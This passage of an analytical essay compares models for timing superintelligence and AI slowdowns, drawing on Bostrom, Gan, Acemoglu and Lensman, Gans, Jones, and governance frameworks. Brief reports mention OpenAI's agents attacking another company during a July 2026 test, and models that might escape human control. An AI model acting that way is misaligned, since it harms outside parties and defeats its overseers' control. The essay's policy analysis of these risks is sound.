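His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they live. The average person would then live another 1,400 years or so. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

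(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%

A launch with a 97% chance of killing everybody would still slightly raise average life expectancy, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life gives an expected 42 years.

The limit depends almost entirely on the assumed lifespan. If success gave people only 60 years, rather than the 40 they would have without it, the limit would fall to 33.3%.

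### How long to wait

Developers could also launch later, when safety research has made success more likely. Bostrom's next model assumes that one person in 40 dies each year before the launch and that research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls faster than people die.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. In the first year the risk falls by about two percentage points. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die, but a fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so waiting costs the lives of about 2% who could have been saved. The gain and the loss are almost equal, and the best wait is only eight months. Here are the best waits for some other cases:

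| Yearly cut in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because fast research soon makes waiting unnecessary and slow research reduces the risk too little to justify it. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, someone who puts the risk at 5%, like the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey, would launch at once, while someone who puts it at 75% would wait about 13 years.

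Even in the patient version, launching carries a high risk of killing everyone. If that risk falls by 10% a year, the time to launch under Bostrom's formula is when it is down to about 19%, however high it was at the start.

The short waits also depend on Bostrom's simplifying assumption of a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which he uses because it gives an average of 40 more years of life. In reality, most deaths occur in old age, and the 62 million deaths a year are less than 0.8% of the world's population. If the same formula uses the real rate and accounts for today's population growing older, the eight-month wait becomes roughly ten years. So within Bostrom's own framework, a short delay does existing people about a third as much harm as his model suggests.

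He then assumes that people value later years of life less. With a *discount rate* of 3%, a year of life counts 3% less for each year that passes before you live it, so a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% of a year now. This alone lowers the limit in the simple launch-or-never model from 97% to about 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing a year of life many centuries from now as much as next year.

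If life after the launch is also better than life now, people have more reason to hurry. But most people value extra years less when they already expect a great many, which is a reason for caution. Few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The table shows how these changes affect the best wait when research cuts the risk by 10% a year:

| What counts | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
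|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all equal | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Years of life, discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounted, with life twice as good after the launch | launch now | 6.7 years |
| The same, with extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Bostrom takes the last adjustment, a mild one, from health economics estimates of how people trade length of life against risk. With this adjustment alone, someone would reject the coin toss but just about accept a 60% chance of doubling their remaining life against a 40% chance of dying today. I doubt many people would take that bet.

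### Fast to the capability, then a pause

Bostrom advises reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety researchers to learn most once they can study the finished system directly, perhaps with its help. Until then, they must work on weaker models and guess which findings will carry over.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, then 25% a year for a year, and much more slowly afterwards. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers it to about 10%. In another scenario, the system is five years away. If developers could build it immediately, the best choice in his model would be to do so and then pause for the same 1.3 years. They would still launch 3.7 years earlier than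 they could have without speeding up development.

This advice restrains deployment, not capability. It is almost the reverse of Amodei's waiting period, which would limit a company's research with a new model but not its sales.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) tests whether a late pause is best. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's example, in which 18 months of development at full speed carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. The company can pause for 12 months and move its research chips to safety work. If safety work is equally productive throughout and its lessons stay useful, the best time to pause is at the beginning, which cuts the risk to 15%. Pausing at the beginning is still best if safety work becomes three times as productive by the end. A late pause is clearly better only if half of what researchers learn early on also becomes useless later.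 The best pause then begins in month nine, and the risk is 27% instead of 30%.

The late pause does badly partly because Gan counts the danger from a powerful model still in development. Bostrom mostly treats the system as harmless until launch, though he also considers a case in which the death rate doubles before then, which shortens the best pause. Gan's assumption looks more realistic since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test. A developer following Bostrom's advice would have to contain a far more capable system for months while people experimented on it.

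Bostrom is wary of government pauses for other reasons. A pause that comes too early may make people less willing to accept another when they need it, and an exemption for national security could push research into the military. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He adds that a pause would prolong our exposure to harms from existing AI that better AI might have reduced. He prefers that a leading company slow down voluntarily, because it would end its slowdown when a rival caught up, but he admits that any lead is now only a few months.

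### Killing 97% to save 3%

Bostrom also posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, where a reader questioned footnote 21, which says that the probability of catastrophe could instead stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The reader asked what the simple model implies about a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and would give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. People would again get 42 more years on average, so the model favours this launch too, though nearly everyone would call it monstrous.

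The reader then argued that the original gamble is even worse, because if 3% of people survive for certain, they can have children and rebuild, whereas the gamble will probably leave nobody. Anyone who cares at all about future generations should therefore prefer the certain massacre, so if the massacre is indefensible, the gamble is too.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable". He pointed out that his later models account for some of what it omits. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to continue, even if the outcomes were equally good by some measure. People who care about equality would also object to the massacre because it would leave a few people with enormously long lives and everyone else with nothing.

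The reply about acceptability is fair, although Bostrom's own table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". The distinction between killing and allowing is a weaker defence, because a company that launches a system it thinks has a large chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting technology take its course. As the reader noted, launching at high risk is also justified under the later models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching at a 32% risk is still best in the version that counts only years of life.

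### Future people, and people who want there to be some

Many of the other objections on the forum concerned people who do not exist yet. Bostrom's earlier writing gave these people enormous weight, and in 2003 he argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. In the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not call the person-affecting stance correct or endorse it all things considered. He wanted to work out what it implies because it might be part of a more plausible view.

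That answers critics who think Bostrom has abandoned future generations. It is a weaker answer to Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, who pointed out that a count of life-years leaves out some wishes of people alive today, such as that the world not end. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes but thought this one belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he had put off and might never write.

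He thinks love for particular people roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. But even if only existing people count, what they want could still count, and many of them want humanity to continue after they die. I can't see a similar opposing wish that would cancel this one out.

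Another reader calculated how much longer people could wait if they had a modest concern for the future. In the case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months, which gives people an expected 1,120 years of life. If they would give up 10% of that for future generations, leaving about 1,008 years, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. The reader acknowledged that the test is crude, but it shows that the case for hurrying depends on people caring almost nothing about what happens after them.

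Häggström is harsher in *Full speed ahead!*. He calls the position abhorrent in present circumstances and rejects the defence that Bostrom is only exploring one ethical view. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if the work they postpone might come too late. He also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

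Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answered a similar complaint on the forum by comparing the choice to surgery, where the patient makes the final decision but someone can still analyse the options to inform it.

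The surgery comparison fits worst on consent, because a patient who agrees to an operation risks only his own life, while launching AI also risks the lives of people who never agreed to it. But a delay affects people without their consent too. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. A woman of 85 and her 20-year-old grandson could reasonably vote in opposite ways on a delay even if they agreed about every probability.

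### Would superintelligence deliver the years?

In Bostrom's simple model, a successful launch always gives everyone 1,400 years of life. Suppose instead that it does so only some of the time, and otherwise leaves people with the 40 years they already had. If the chance of the longer life is one in ten, the average after a successful launch is 176 years, and the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 77%. If the chance is one in a hundred, the highest risk worth taking is 25%. Scepticism about the medicine therefore greatly weakens the case for launching only if it is strong.

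Some outcomes could also be worse than an early death. One commenter feared that the people who controlled a well-behaved superintelligence would use it to dominate everyone else permanently. Bostrom's calculation leaves out such outcomes because it gives every year of life a positive value.

Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials and more time to spread around the world. But delay still harms patients when trials are slow. If a treatment takes ten years to reach them, discovering it a year later means they get it a year later.

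Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. Several commenters thought Bostrom should have estimated how likely this is, since it would let people wait more safely. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify launching superintelligence later, and that more limited AI might contribute to that progress. He sees this as another reason to make any pause as late as possible. But it is also a reason to use existing AI for medical research, which can continue during a slowdown.

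### What existing models can still do

For someone who does not expect superintelligence to end ageing, the main harm of delay is that ordinary improvements arrive later. Gan estimates that if a company put all its computing power into safety research for 7.5 months and then resumed development, its customers would lose 4.1% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. The estimated loss rises to 13% under a stricter version of the plan, which leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe.

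These percentages are small because Gan assumes rapid growth in computing power, so most of the five-year value comes near the end. Under the stricter plan, customers get nothing for the first two years, which would severely disrupt anyone who relies on the service and probably bankrupt the company. A slowdown that moves chips to customers, as the AI Futures Project proposes, would have the opposite effect at first.

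Existing models could also do far more good than they do now. Some of the best evidence comes from models that companies replaced long ago. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers who received an assistant built on GPT-3. The workers resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced improved the most.

In a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits in Nairobi, the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI gave some clinicians a GPT-4o tool that checked their decisions. Reviewers found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without the tool. The benefit appeared only after Penda coached its staff to use it, the study did not show a clear improvement in how patients felt afterwards, and OpenAI was testing its own model. Most clinics in poor countries have no such tool, and they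 would not need a better model to start using one.

More specialised systems also have benefits that have yet to reach many people. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read breast scans found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work. Waymo's researchers reported that its driverless cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had on the same roads. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads every year, and very few of them live where driverless taxis operate.

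Staff training, money and regulation limit the spread of these systems much more than frontier capability does. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, a delay of a year or two at the frontier would harm most people less than one would expect from model release dates. For example, a clinic still deciding whether to use AI would lose little if a better version came out a year later.

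None of this replaces the discoveries that existing systems can't make. A patient whose disease needs such a discovery would lose the full year, regardless of the coaching in Nairobi. Bostrom's largest numbers also concern ageing, which nobody expects GPT-4o to cure.

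## How can frequent moderate harm be weighed against a possible catastrophe?

A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad advice every week does frequent, limited harm, while a catastrophe might never happen but could kill everyone. The usual way to compare them is by *expected loss*, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing £1,000 has an expected loss of £10, so by this method it is as bad as losing £10 for certain.

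### A break-even rule

If we compare expected losses, slowing AI development for T years is better than not slowing it when

cut in the probability of catastrophe × loss in a catastrophe > T × (yearly benefit forgone + yearly change in everyday harm)

Every term has to be in the same unit, and lives are the easiest one to start with. The last term is positive if a slowdown increases everyday harm and negative if it reduces it.

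Suppose the slowdown lasts two years and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The table shows how much harm a slowdown could cause and still be worthwhile.

| Cut in the probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths avoided | Per year of slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 800 million | 400 million |
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | 40 million |
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | 4 million |
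| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 400,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 4,000 |

If a two-year slowdown cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, the expected deaths avoided each year would equal almost two-thirds of the world's 62 million yearly deaths. A smaller catastrophe might kill 80 million people, in which case the same cut would avoid 800,000 expected deaths, or 400,000 a year.

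We can also apply the rule in reverse. We start with the harm a slowdown might cause, rather than a guess at the probability of catastrophe, and ask how large a cut in that probability would justify the slowdown. The harm figures below are invented, and the fraud figure uses a common American valuation of about $10 million for preventing one death.

| What each year of a two-year slowdown might cost | In lives per year | Cut needed to break even |
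|---|---|---|
| AI fraud of $100 billion a year gets a tenth worse | 1,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| Worse medical advice kills more people | 10,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| The world waits for advances that would prevent 1% of deaths | 620,000 | 0.016 points |
| The world waits for advances that would prevent 10% of deaths | 6.2 million | 0.16 points |
| The world waits for advances that would prevent every death | 62 million | 1.55 points |

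The loss figure in the fraud row is more than a hundred times the AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI for 2025, yet the cut needed is still tiny. Valuing a life at $1 million, which may suit poorer countries better, raises the cut needed to 1 in 400,000.

For anyone who thinks a slowdown would reduce the risk of extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point, the exact amount of everyday harm hardly matters, but the benefits lost by delaying AI can matter a lot. The AI Futures Project's example implies a cut of about two points for someone who puts the risk at 5%, which would outweigh even the loss in the last row. For someone who starts at 0.38%, the cut is less than 0.2 points, and whether the slowdown is worthwhile depends on how much good the delayed AI would have done.

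Everyday harm could be the deciding factor for someone who thinks a slowdown would barely change the risk of catastrophe, or would raise it by giving the lead to a less careful country. That person would need to know whether a slowdown makes everyday harm worse. This is disputed, because a slowdown would keep error-prone models in use for longer but could also delay automated scams. If a slowdown reduced everyday harm by more than the benefits it gave up, it would be worthwhile even with no risk of catastrophe.

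The calculation in lives also leaves out almost everything people complain about in current AI. A humiliated schoolgirl and a pensioner who has lost her savings are still alive, so the calculation excludes their suffering unless someone decides what fraction of a life it equals.

### Adopting slowly when there is no way back

Economists have built more detailed versions of this comparison. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but might turn out to be harmful. If the new technology is harmful, some industries that have adopted it can't switch back. Their example is schools that can't get rid of chatbots after finding that the chatbots harm learning.

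They assume that the damage grows with the new technology's capability, since a better language model writes better disinformation. They also assume that people learn about the danger just by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one.

An industry should switch when this year's gain is larger than the expected loss from getting stuck. If the new technology suits every industry equally well, the rule is

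N − O > m × k × s × [O/(r − g) + (D − 1) × N/(r − G)]

N and O are the yearly outputs of the new and old technologies, which grow at rates G and g. m is the current probability that the new technology is harmful, k is the yearly rate at which a harmful technology causes its disaster, and s is the chance of being unable to stop using that technology afterwards. D is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, and r is the rate at which people discount the future. The bracket adds up the lost output and damage over all later years.

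In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, m starts at 20%, k is 5%, s is 50% and r is 4%. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. After 20 years without a disaster, m has fallen to about 8%, and the new technology produces 12.7% more than the old. An industry where the damage would equal output faces an expected loss of about 10.5% of the old output a year, which is less than the gain, so it should switch. An industry where the damage would be five times output faces an expected loss of about 78%, so it should wait. The last industries switch after a little over 40 years.

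If the new technology grows faster, at 3.8% a year, full adoption takes longer, almost 60 years. There are two reasons for this. Faster growth makes a disaster worse, because damage rises with capability. It also makes the distant future so rich that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. The safest industries switch sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, while the most dangerous ones wait longer. Faster growth also doesn't delay adoption where the damage would be smaller than the benefit.

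Without regulation, companies would adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social network. They show that a government can improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until it looks safer, while letting other industries use it freely.

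The model is about how widely people use AI, so it supports restraint on deployment more directly than restraint on capability. In the model, the old technology is also harmless, whereas during a real slowdown people would keep using today's error-prone chatbots. Adding that harm to the model would make the old technology less attractive and favour switching sooner.

### Learning about harm by letting it happen

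The economist Joshua Gans (not the Gan discussed earlier) accepts the general approach but thinks waiting may teach people very little. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he assumes that some harms become visible only when people use AI in the real world. For instance, researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot gives the right answer, but not what happens when a whole generation of pupils has one.

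In the simplest version there are two periods. AI brings a benefit of b in each, but if it is harmful it also does damage of d, which is larger than b. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the likelier they are to discover any harm before the second. If they can then stop using it, full use in the first period is worthwhile when

b − md + f(1 − m)b > 0

where m is the probability that AI is harmful and f is how much the second period counts compared with the first. (The manuscript's final formula has a minus sign where this payoff implies a plus.)

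Suppose the benefit b is 1, the harm d is 3 and the weight f on the second period is 0.9. If a government could learn nothing from the first period, it should allow AI only if the chance that it is harmful is below one in three. At a 40% chance, the first period has an expected loss of 0.2. But by the second period the government knows whether the AI is harmful and keeps it only if it is harmless, which is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 in advance. The total expected value is 0.34, so the government should allow AI despite the expected loss in the first period. The same is true for any chance of harm below about 49%.

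If people can't stop using AI once they start, the advice is more cautious. With the same numbers, full use from the beginning is best only if the chance of harm is below about 21%. At 25%, it is best to start at about 78% of full use.

Whether to delay or hurry therefore depends on how people learn. Harm that is hard to undo is a reason to delay if people learn by waiting, but they should hurry if they learn by using AI and can withdraw it later. Schools' experience with ChatGPT supports Gans, because the product prepared teachers much more than years of warnings had. OpenAI's discovery in July that its agents would attack another company supports the other view to some extent, because it came from a test rather than public use, although the test itself did damage outside OpenAI.

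Gans explicitly addresses harms like misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, and the argument suits them. It can't extend to extinction, because there would be no second period in which to use the lesson. A government could reasonably let people try a new chatbot to learn about its everyday harms while refusing to learn about loss of control in the same way.

### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; journal version 2024) deals only with extinction. Jones assumes that AI raises consumption growth to 10% a year, but that each year of using it brings a small chance that everyone dies. He then examines how long to keep using it.

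The answer depends on how much people would pay for another year of life. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Jones shows that it is best to keep using AI until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth from AI ÷ yearly risk of extinction

With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the right side is 10. The left side is 6 today, so people should use AI until they are rich enough for the left side to reach 10. With a 2% risk, the right side is 5, which is already below the left side, so they should stop at once. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". The advice reverses when the risk goes from 1% to 2%, and nobody can tell those two risks apart.

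If AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, how long people should use it depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often assume that doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of happiness whether they are poor or rich. On that assumption, people should run AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer if they survive but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, as many economists think, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption would be up 57% and the total risk would be 4%.

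In a second version, the question is what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for a permanent improvement. The rows differ in how fast extra consumption loses value.

| Value of extra consumption falls | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

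In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much wealth can improve a life. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, and Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence early rests mainly on them. An argument for speed based on prosperity is therefore far weaker than one based on medicine, though the medical benefits need separate evidence.

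The model has no term for everyday harm, but we can roughly estimate the effect of adding one by assuming that bad advice and fraud reduce growth. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, they would have to cancel four of the ten percentage points of growth to justify stopping AI. Current everyday harm is far smaller than that in money terms.

Jones also leaves out the possibility of paying to make AI safer, which a 2025 follow-up paper considers. The paper notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid pandemic to deal with a risk of death of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, even without counting future generations. That is more than the country produces per person in a year.

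### Dividing the computers

Two papers from November 2026 look more closely at how a slowdown would reduce risk. Both treat a company's computing power as divided among capability research, safety research and customers, and start from the AI Futures Project's example of a 75% risk at full speed.

In the paper on risk ceilings, Gan describes the danger at any moment as

monthly risk = (risk of having the current model + risk of each step up × speed) × share of the danger that safety research has not removed

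A company that slows down spends longer with each model, and the steps are no less dangerous. If safety research removes none of the danger in the extra time, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring researchers to use 21-month-old models raises it by 16.8 percentage points.

A year's pause at the very start is an exception. It lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, because the first model is fairly safe and computing power keeps growing. When work resumes, the company gets through the later, more dangerous models faster. That result depends on faster steps being no more dangerous, which people who worry about compute overhang would dispute.

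Gan also asks what a regulator can promise. In the example, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as a ceiling of roughly 1.6% a month per company allows, so safety researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. With every chip used for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least about 17 months. A regulator who allows 30 months in total can promise to meet both the ceiling and the deadline only after ruling out that safety research is less than 57% as productive as the example assumes, and nobody has measured that productivity.

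The other paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines where the chips for safety research should come from. The shares for safety research, capability research and customers add up to 100%, so more for safety means less for customers or capability research. Taking chips from capability research delays every improvement customers would have received, while taking them from customers leaves frontier capabilities advancing at the same speed.

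Taking chips for safety work from customers sacrifices less than taking them from capability research if customers will get at least 63.5% of the chips once the frontier is finished. Some chips should come from capability research too if customers' share will be smaller. If customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have had over 18 months, about two months' worth, and those chips go to safety work early in the period, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. A starting risk of 25% falls to 14%. Slowing capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point.

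This policy reduces catastrophic risk without slowing capability, a combination that is missing from the usual argument about pausing. It does the opposite of the AI Futures Project's pause, which would send every chip to customers. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, cutting the risk from 75% to 51% would save an expected 1.9 billion lives, in exchange for about two months of AI service. But low research productivity would weaken this policy more than most, because better safety research is its only benefit.

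Neither paper has a term for harm to customers. More service always counts as a benefit in both, so a fabricated court citation counts the same as a correct one.

| Model | What goes wrong | Harm from weaker systems |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | The new technology proves harmful and some industries can't abandon it | Includes disinformation, but treats the older technology as harmless |
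| Gans | AI in use proves harmful | Yes, for current AI, compared with not using it |
| Jones | Extinction | None |
| Gan on risk ceilings | Loss of human control | None |
| Gan on dividing computing power | Loss of human control | None |

None of the five models includes the harm that limited AI systems would keep causing while frontier development slowed. Anyone who cites the models to show that slowing down is right or wrong on balance has to account for that harm separately.

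### Ranking without a common unit

Governments rarely calculate like this. They more often sort risks into groups and respond to each differently. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by researchers from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge, is a recent example. It assesses each situation on two scales. *Urgency* depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long there is to stop it. *Potential consequences* depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether it is reversible.

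| | Limited consequences | Wide or lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Test before deployment and keep the means to intervene |
| **Less urgent** | Routine management and regular review | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |

A wave of voice-cloning scams would fall in the top left, where platforms and banks should share reports, warn people and help victims. The slow effects of AI on jobs and schooling belong in the bottom right, where governments should track different groups of people and adjust training or teaching. A model that could help someone make a weapon, or escape human control, belongs in the top right. For advances that might lead to superintelligence, the researchers recommend caution in research, development and use until there is adequate evidence that people can control the result.

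An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to invent a probability of extinction or decide how many scams equal one death. It also shows that many responses do not compete. Helping fraud victims and testing frontier models mostly involve different people, and a country can usually afford both.

But the two scales leave out probability. A disaster with a one-in-ten chance and one with a one-in-a-billion chance fall into the same category if both would be vast and sudden. Urgency is also easier to see when harm makes the news. The World Internet Conference cites a monitor of media reports that recorded about 4,600 AI incidents and hazards in 2025, up from 2,700 the year before. The conference warns that growth in reports is not the same as growth in harm.

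The researchers acknowledge that they set no numerical thresholds, so two officials could agree about all the evidence and still put the same model in different boxes. The boxes also don't show what to do when one response affects another. If testing models for longer before release would leave people with a less accurate chatbot for six months, an official still has to compare the two harms to decide whether the tests are worth it, even if nobody writes down the numbers.

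Official standards do not settle how to compare them either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two widely used definitions of risk. A general standard defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include missed opportunities. A safety standard defines it as the probability and severity of harm, and Ziosi and colleagues prefer this definition for frontier AI. Under the safety definition, a cure that arrives two years late may not count as a risk, so the choice of standard can leave one side of the break-even rule out of the calculation.

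### Can one scale hold all of this?

The most obvious objection to comparing expected losses is that the probabilities are guesses. Estimates of the risk from AI in the sources above run from 0.38% to 75%, so an advocate can get any answer by choosing among them. It helps to run the rule in reverse and calculate how much a slowdown would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. People may still disagree, but they can argue about a specific question, such as whether a slowdown would cut the risk by more than 0.16 percentage points. This doesn't help when the necessary cut is one in a million, because nobody can tell whether a slowdown would lower the risk of extinction by a millionth or raise it by a millionth.

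If future people count, even a tiny chance of extinction can outweigh frequent moderate harm. Bostrom has estimated that the Earth could support at least 10 million billion more human lives. If extinction would lose all of them, then cutting its probability by one in a billion saves 10 million lives in expectation. That would outweigh the harm from bad advice, fraud and most wars. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *Pascal's mugging*, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises an enormous reward for your wallet, and who can always promise enough to make up for your doubts.

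Small risks add up, which is a problem for philosophers who would ignore probabilities below a certain level. If companies take 10,000 separate decisions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of ending the world, the total risk is about 1%, although the risk from each decision looks negligible. It is also unfair to dismiss people who put the risk from AI at several per cent as if they were relying on tiny probabilities. That objection applies to people who admit that the chance is minute but argue that the number of future lives makes up for it.

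Counting future generations usually favours caution, but not in every model. Jones finds that if AI brings unlimited wealth without longer lives, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. But Jones compares using AI with never using it, whereas governments are deciding whether to slow it down. A two-year slowdown would deprive later generations of very little compared with extinction, so counting them strengthens the case for slowing down, provided that doing so reduces the risk. Everyday harm changes this little, because a two-year delay in improving chatbots would hardly affect people in the distant future.

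**Irreversibility.** A government can slow AI for six months, look at the evidence and decide again, whereas the break-even rule treats a slowdown as a single decision. Suppose the next model is equally likely to carry a 2% risk of extinction or no risk, and six months of tests would show which. Going ahead now would cause 80 million expected deaths. Testing first would avoid all of them if nobody then released a dangerous model, and would give up a quarter of the benefits lost in a fixed two-year slowdown. The example assumes that the tests work, but METR was not confident that Anthropic's tests would detect a higher risk.

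Extinction is the clearest case of an irreversible harm, but it isn't the only one. If a slowdown delays a treatment, the deaths of people waiting for it are also irreversible. Nobody can delete every copy of an open-weight model or a fake nude picture either. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to be careful about particular steps, such as publishing a model's files, but it does not always favour going slower.

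Expected totals don't show how harm is distributed. The total is the same whether ten million people lose £100 each or a thousand people lose £1 million each, but most people would think the second much worse. The harms of current AI are unevenly spread, with sexual deepfakes mostly targeting women and girls. Extinction would affect everyone, but people differ in how much risk of it they would accept to become richer. Under one of Jones's assumptions, someone with half the average American's consumption would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth, while someone with twice the average would accept less than 0.8%.

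This could mean that calls for caution reflect the comfort of the people who make them, although the calculation assumes that the poor would share fully in the growth. If most of it went to shareholders in AI companies, poor people would run the same risk for much less benefit. Money is also a bad measure of harm across incomes, because a rich person can pay more to avoid the same injury. A fraud in Zurich will tend to count for more in a dollar total than one in Lagos that leaves a family without food.

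**Rights.** Some harms seem wrong to weigh against benefits at all. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thought the station should rescue him however many millions were watching, because no viewer's disappointment comes close to his pain, and adding up the disappointments doesn't change that. Similarly, a schoolgirl whose classmates have made a fake nude picture of her has a complaint that no number of satisfied users of image generators can outweigh.

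The people a catastrophe would kill, unlike people watching a football match, have claims at least as strong as those of a deepfake victim. Her rights mean that governments may not treat the harm to her as acceptable under either policy, but they don't show that deepfakes should take priority. A government can often respect her rights whether AI development is fast or slow, by banning tools that make fake nude images of people and requiring platforms to remove the pictures.

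Rights are also relevant to the catastrophe itself. Without the consent that Häggström asks for, it is hard to see how paying customers could make it permissible for a company to take a 1% chance of killing everyone. Yet every driver imposes a very small risk of death on strangers, and few people think that violates the strangers' rights. The limit on the risk one person may impose on others must lie somewhere between these two cases, but appealing to rights alone isn't enough to locate it. Regulators have found such limits for aircraft and medicines, after decades of accidents and trials. For frontier AI, Ziosi and colleagues still list deciding how much risk is acceptable as an area with unresolved problems.

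## Do the two kinds of risk feed each other, or compete for attention?

The break-even rule treats everyday harm and the chance of catastrophe as independent. But everyday harm might make a catastrophe more likely, and if so, the rule gives it too little weight. Alarm about catastrophe might also draw money and legislators' time away from reducing everyday harm, so campaigning about the larger risk could make the smaller one worse.

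### Small harms as a cause of large ones

The philosopher Toby Ord calls something an existential *risk factor* if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without necessarily being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not kill everyone but could push countries to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that AI already in use is such a risk factor. They wrote before ChatGPT was released, so they mostly had in mind the software that chooses what people see on social media, along with surveillance and hacking tools.

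In one diagram, arrows run from present-day AI to six dangers: nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change, natural disasters, uncontrolled AI and lasting repressive regimes. Two of the routes raise the risk of uncontrolled AI. In one, countries or companies in an arms race skip safety work to stay ahead and are still skipping it when they build something truly dangerous. In the other, false and inflammatory content divides the public, legislators become unwilling to compromise, and laws against serious dangers fail to pass.

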